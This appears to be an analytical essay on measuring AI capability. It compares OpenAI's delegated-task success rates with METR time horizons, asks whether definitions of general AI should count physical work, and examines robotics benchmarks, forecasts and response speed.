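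Staff also choose what to delegate. They have little reason to give agents work they expect them to fail at, so OpenAI's low success rates would presumably be even lower across all research tasks. But a shift toward harder assignments could explain why the rates have grown slowly. Suppose that success on easy assignments rises from 40% to 70% and on hard ones from 5% to 30%, while the share of hard assignments grows from a tenth to a half. The overall rate rises by only 13.5 points, from 36.5% to 50%, although agents have improved by at least 25 points on both kinds. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved.

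The benchmark results are changing too. Kinniment and colleagues found that models did worse on more expensive tasks, and much of the work at an AI company involves expensive experiments. A horizon measured on such tasks would be shorter, which would bring it closer to OpenAI's figures.

Differences between insiders and newcomers could therefore account for most of the 33-fold gap, and expensive tasks for some of the rest. Vague requests, missing context and stricter judges could plausibly explain the remaining factor of perhaps two to seven. This estimate depends mostly on whether OpenAI's classifier estimated the time an insider or a newcomer would need. The company could check by timing some of its own researchers and some newcomers on a sample of the delegated tasks.

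## Measuring robotics and general reasoning separately

OpenAI's and Google's figures cover work that people do on computers. Every economy also depends on physical work such as cooking, driving, building and nursing, and definitions of AI capability differ on whether it counts.

### Definitions with and without physical tasks

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article by Mark Gubrud on military technologies. According to Morris and colleagues, Gubrud meant systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Later definitions mostly dropped the industrial and military uses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the field narrowed its goal partly because it became obvious that machines would keep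 struggling to handle objects. In her account, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

Researchers have also given better reasons for the narrower goal. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but aren't a prerequisite for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Google DeepMind's newer framework, by Burnell and colleagues, is less strict. They would include motor control, the ability to control a body or a robot, in their tests, but they treat it as skill in carrying out an action, separate from skill in choosing one.

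The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter could easily include physical work, though the Charter doesn't mention robots. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since the Charter dates from 2018 and a company can drop a line of research without changing its definitions.

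Two questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, illustrate the two approaches. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) does not require a robot, but the companion question on "general AI" does. Its criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, call for one unified system that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions. The same system must also pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

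| When forecasters answered | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap reflects both how much longer robots will take and the harder Turing test in the general question. The mid-2026 forecast for general AI also had a wide range, from March 2028 to October 2036.

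The robot requirement is easier than it looks because the system can have whatever "appropriate actuators" it needs and a single demonstration is enough. A robot that failed on nine kits and completed the tenth would pass, but it would not have the capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, because they require reliable success.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. The usual explanation for this, now known as Moravec's paradox, is that animals have been seeing, grasping and walking for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people are bad at it and find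 it impressive. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which makes those skills hard to reverse engineer.

The explanation predicts the order of progress badly. Programs were good at recognising faces years before they could hold a decent conversation, even though conversation is the more recent skill in evolutionary terms. The explanation also fits poorly with Chollet's view that evolution passes on very little information, though how bodies move is the sort of stable feature it could pass on.

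The examples may also be misleading. People remember chess and laundry because the results were surprising. They rarely cite multiplying two numbers with a pencil, which is easy for both people and machines, or predicting next year's share prices, which is hard for both. Testing whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines would require a random sample of tasks.

A simpler explanation is that people write down their reasoning but not their movements. A model can learn from millions of written arguments, while hardly anyone has recorded the forces their fingers apply when buttoning a shirt. If this explains most of the gap, recording more movements should help robots a lot. The paradox would then reflect the available data as much as the nature of intelligence.

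### Whether physical skills improve more slowly

The main argument for measuring robotics separately is that robotics and reasoning advance at different rates and for different reasons, so a single score would hide how each is changing. The best evidence about the rates is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applies the time-horizon method to tasks beyond METR's own. In mid-2025, horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double.

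METR calculated the Tesla figure from reports of how far cars travelled between disengagements, when the driver takes over. It assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. Suppose drivers take over once every 100 miles on average, and half of those miles are in cities. At the assumed speeds, that is once every 150 minutes. If the risk is constant, the 50% horizon is 150 × ln 2, or 104 minutes.

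A car that needs a human to intervene every few hours still needs a driver. To have a 99.99% chance of getting through an hour, it would have to average 10,000 hours between failures. Getting there from 150 minutes would take 12 doublings, which is 20 years at Tesla's rate, or four years if the doubling time is four months.

The 20-month figure is not a reliable measure of the speed of progress in robotics. It describes only Tesla, and METR thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead. Tesla owners may switch the software on only where they expect it to work. More importantly, driving was the only domain in the study that METR measured in ordinary use. The others were benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work and easier to train for. Progress in driving may therefore look slow because it was measured in real traffic rather than because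 driving is a physical task.

A driving horizon also measures how rarely the car fails, whereas a software horizon measures how difficult a problem the agent can solve. Ten hours of driving is much like ten separate one-hour drives, so by METR's own rule it is closer to a series of short tasks than to one long task. The data on robot arms are weaker still, because METR rated 18 tasks by the length of their demonstrations instead of timing people.

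The study also shows that AI can be much less capable in one domain than in another and still improve at a similar rate in both. Agents' horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but they were growing about as fast, roughly two years behind. Horizons for robot arms could be following a similar trend from an even lower starting point.

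### Robot results in 2026

The gap in level is large. *RoboDojo* (2026) compares robot policies, programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Its physical test has 18 tasks, such as stacking bowls and packing a backpack, spread across three models of two-armed robot. Each policy tries each task ten times. In the July results, the best of ten policies, π0.5, succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%). It stacked the bowls in six of ten trials but never managed to insert a charger. Expert human operators controlling the same robots succeeded every time.

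The simulated test has 42 tasks of five kinds. The table compares Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the policy with the best average, to human operators who controlled the simulated arms through virtual reality.

| Kind of simulated task | Best policy on average | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes and objects | 8% | 88% |
| Precise movements | 8% | 64% |
| Many steps | 15% | 74% |
| Remembering earlier events | 12% | 74% |
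| New tasks that use learned skills | 0.6% | 80% |
| Average | 9% | 76% |

On new tasks, even the best of the 30 policies tested succeeded less than 2% of the time. The policies had practised the necessary skills, such as grasping, but not in the context of these tasks. By Chollet's standard, which counts the ability to learn new tasks, they have almost no generality. They also cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings. Changing the lighting, background, clutter and objects reduced Hy-Embodied's score, which gives credit for partial progress, from 22 out of 100 to less than 2.

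Other tests give higher figures. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, the policy wall-oss-preview, built by the same team as the benchmark, succeeded 53.9% of the time in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Another policy, DreamZero, completed fewer than 5% of the tasks but earned 34 points out of 100 for partial progress. Partial progress shows researchers where a policy gets stuck, but an unfinished task may have no practical use.

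We can compare these tasks with METR's very roughly by length. The 1,800 demonstrations for *RoboDojo*'s physical tasks lasted 17.9 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each. So the best policy usually failed at tasks that take a skilled operator about half a minute. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at around 16 hours, about 1,600 times as long. The policies had only 100 demonstrations per task to learn from, and companies' private systems may do better, but closing the gap would take a very large improvement.

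In autumn 2026, AI systems also produced new mathematical proofs that computers could check step by step. A single invalid step ruins a proof, so mathematics is no more tolerant of error than robotics. In mathematics, though, a computer can find the invalid step and the system can try again, thousands of times if necessary, without breaking anything.

### Hardware, data and safety

*RoboDojo* suggests that robot policies fail at its tasks because they control the robot badly, not because of the hardware, which people often blame for the slow progress of robots. Human operators could do every task with the same arms and grippers, so better motors would not have helped the policies much. The operators did have more than 1,500 hours of practice, had helped to record the training data, and may have had a better view than the policies got from the robot's three cameras. The designers also presumably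 chose tasks that the arms could do, so the result doesn't show that robots have adequate hardware for other tasks, such as kneading a stiff dough or lifting a patient.

The shortage of data is a more convincing explanation. An operator needs at least an hour to record an hour of movement, while language models learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. But a thousand operators who each recorded 1,000 hours a year would produce a million hours annually. The shortage is a matter of cost, so it could ease if investors paid for more recording.

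Physical trials are also slow, because someone has to reset the scene after each one and make sure that nothing gets damaged. *RoboDojo* cites resetting, safety and hardware costs as reasons for limiting its physical test to ten trials per task, compared with 150 for most policies in simulation. Results from so few trials are imprecise. Six successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Testers can run many more trials in simulation, but then they have to show that the simulated objects slip, bend and stick as real ones do.

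### When speed is part of success

Some tasks have deadlines set by physical events. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour, or 27 metres a second, needs 51 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If an obstacle comes into view 80 metres ahead, the system driving the car has just over one second to decide to brake. If it takes two seconds, the car will hit the obstacle at about 42 miles an hour. Similarly, a robot catching a ball has to finish its calculation before the ball lands.

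A proof found after eleven days is as valid as one found in an hour, although the delay may be expensive. Burnell and colleagues, who also use the example of a self-driving car, recommend measuring response speed alongside every cognitive ability rather than treating it as an ability itself.

But physical tasks and tasks with a natural deadline are not the same set.

| | No natural deadline | Natural deadline |
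|---|---|---|
| Little or no movement to control | Proving a theorem | Interpreting a live speech |
| Movement to control | Assembling a model car | Driving a real one |

The parts of the model Ferrari don't move while the robot plans, so a slow system could meet Metaculus's robotics criterion. A robotics score therefore can't stand in for a speed score. *RoboDojo* reports success and partial progress but not how quickly a policy finished, so a policy that took ten seconds would score the same as one that took thirty, as long as both met the time limit. On software tasks, METR finds that agents are typically several times as fast as people when they succeed, largely because they take fewer actions. Robots have less scope to save time this way because they still have to move the bowl across the table.

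### What a combined score would hide

An index that combined mathematics and robotics could, like any average, hide a weakness in either one, and a warehouse owner would care a great deal which one was weak. Zhu's statistical evidence of a common factor doesn't justify combining them, because it comes from text benchmarks alone.

This argument would justify separating more than robotics. In METR's study, computer use was also far behind mathematics, and Tesla's driving may well have little in common with folding clothes. If different levels and bottlenecks justify a separate score, evaluators should publish many scores instead of one for reasoning and one for robotics. The split between physical and cognitive tasks is still the most useful place to begin, because physical tasks share a need for recorded movement and for slow, costly trials. Those shared needs are a better reason for the split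 than the rates of progress, which METR's data barely establish.

### The embodiment objection

Some theorists hold that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. On this view, a child learns what "heavy" and "behind" mean by lifting things and crawling around them, and later reasoning builds on that experience. Separating reasoning from movement would then divide what is really one ability. Morris and colleagues accept that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks, or that having one may at least be a good way to learn.

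Even if this is true of how a system acquires its abilities, an evaluator can still test those abilities separately. Separate scores would help to test the theory. If reasoning requires a body, systems trained without one should stop improving at some kinds of reasoning, and systems that control robots should overtake them. A combined score would hide this pattern. The recent proofs show that a system can do very advanced mathematics without a body of its own. A defender can reply that those systems learned from text written by people with bodies, and so borrowed their experience. That is plausible, but it implies that borrowed experience can be enough.

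A more practical objection is that robots increasingly depend on reasoning models. A developer can have such a model break "clear the table" into steps, which a policy then turns into movements. Robotics benchmarks also mix reasoning with movement. In one simulated *RoboDojo* task, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the policy has to remember it and later pick a matching one. A policy may therefore fail the task even if it controls the arm well.

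This is an argument for measuring the skills within each task separately. Suppose a robot chooses the right steps 90% of the time and carries them out successfully 14% of the time. It then completes about 13% of tasks. Perfect planning would raise that only to 14%, while carrying out the steps successfully 50% of the time would raise it to 45%. An evaluator could estimate how well the robot carries out steps by giving it a plan written by a person, and how well it plans by giving a human operator a plan written by the robot's model.

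### Leaving physical work out of the economy

Excluding physical tasks makes economic definitions of AGI much easier to meet. Suppose physical tasks account for 40% of all pay, and AI can do 70% of the other work but only 5% of the physical work. It can do "most" cognitive work, but only 44% of all work (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5%). A company could truthfully announce the 70%, and many people would think it applied to the whole economy. The exclusion is reasonable as long as the company says that the figure covers only cognitive work.

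Many jobs combine physical skill and reasoning in ways that are hard to separate. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks hardly cover the main skills of either. A nurse may notice that a patient is breathing oddly, decide that it matters and turn the patient over in one continuous action. Testing the decision on a written case and the turning on a dummy would not test whether the nurse notices the problem.

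### Surgery, laboratories and remote control

A common definition of a cognitive task, that someone could do it by handling information alone (for example, through a computer), fails for remotely operated machines. A surgeon at the console of a surgical robot receives images and sends commands, so surgery would count as cognitive when done through the robot but not when done by hand. *RoboDojo* similarly lets developers keep a policy on their own server and control the robot over the internet.

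A task is better called physical if success depends on continually adjusting movements in response to sensor readings, wherever the controller is. Cutting tissue is a physical task whether the surgeon holds the scalpel or operates remotely from another city, while deciding from a scan whether to operate is a cognitive one. A long operation contains many tasks of both kinds, which should be scored separately.

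By the same rule, office work includes a small physical element. METR cites a study of the computer-use benchmark OSWorld in which more than 75% of the failed attempts examined included inaccurate mouse clicks, even when the agent had planned the right steps. This is a problem of aim, like a robot's failure to line up a plug. Aim doesn't fully explain poor computer use, because METR found similarly short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a page directly.

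Laboratory work is easier to divide, because scientists already write protocols for other people to follow. An evaluator could give technicians protocols written by an AI system and by experienced chemists, without saying which were which, and compare the results. Jaffe and Sherburn did something similar for computing experiments, with a coding agent in the technician's role. To measure physical skill, the evaluator would give the same good protocol to a robot and a technician. Good technicians quietly correct bad instructions, which can distort the first comparison. If a technician sees that the cells are dying and lowers the temperature, the AI system gets credit for a protocol that would have failed. The evaluator would have to record such corrections and count them against the protocol.

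### A milestone for non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute explicitly excluded physical work from the AGI milestone it put to its panel in April and May 2026 and reported in June. The milestone is a commercially available system that, in every "primarily non-physical occupation", outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it won't rise if people get better with AI's help.

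The definition excludes mainly physical occupations entirely, including any paperwork they involve. It also excludes physical tasks in the remaining occupations, such as an architect's inspection of a building site. Deciding which occupations are "primarily" non-physical still requires judgment, and nursing could be argued either way.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. People who quote 2050 often leave out the condition. When the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century is included, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by around 2057.

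Metaculus's general AI has to build a model car, yet the median forecast for its arrival is about twenty years earlier than the experts' date for a milestone without any physical work. Different people made the two forecasts, which may explain part of the gap. But the Metaculus system needs only one successful robot demonstration and good results on a few tests, while the institute's system must beat nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation. In this comparison, the number of tasks and the standard of performance seem to affect the date more than whether a robot is involved.
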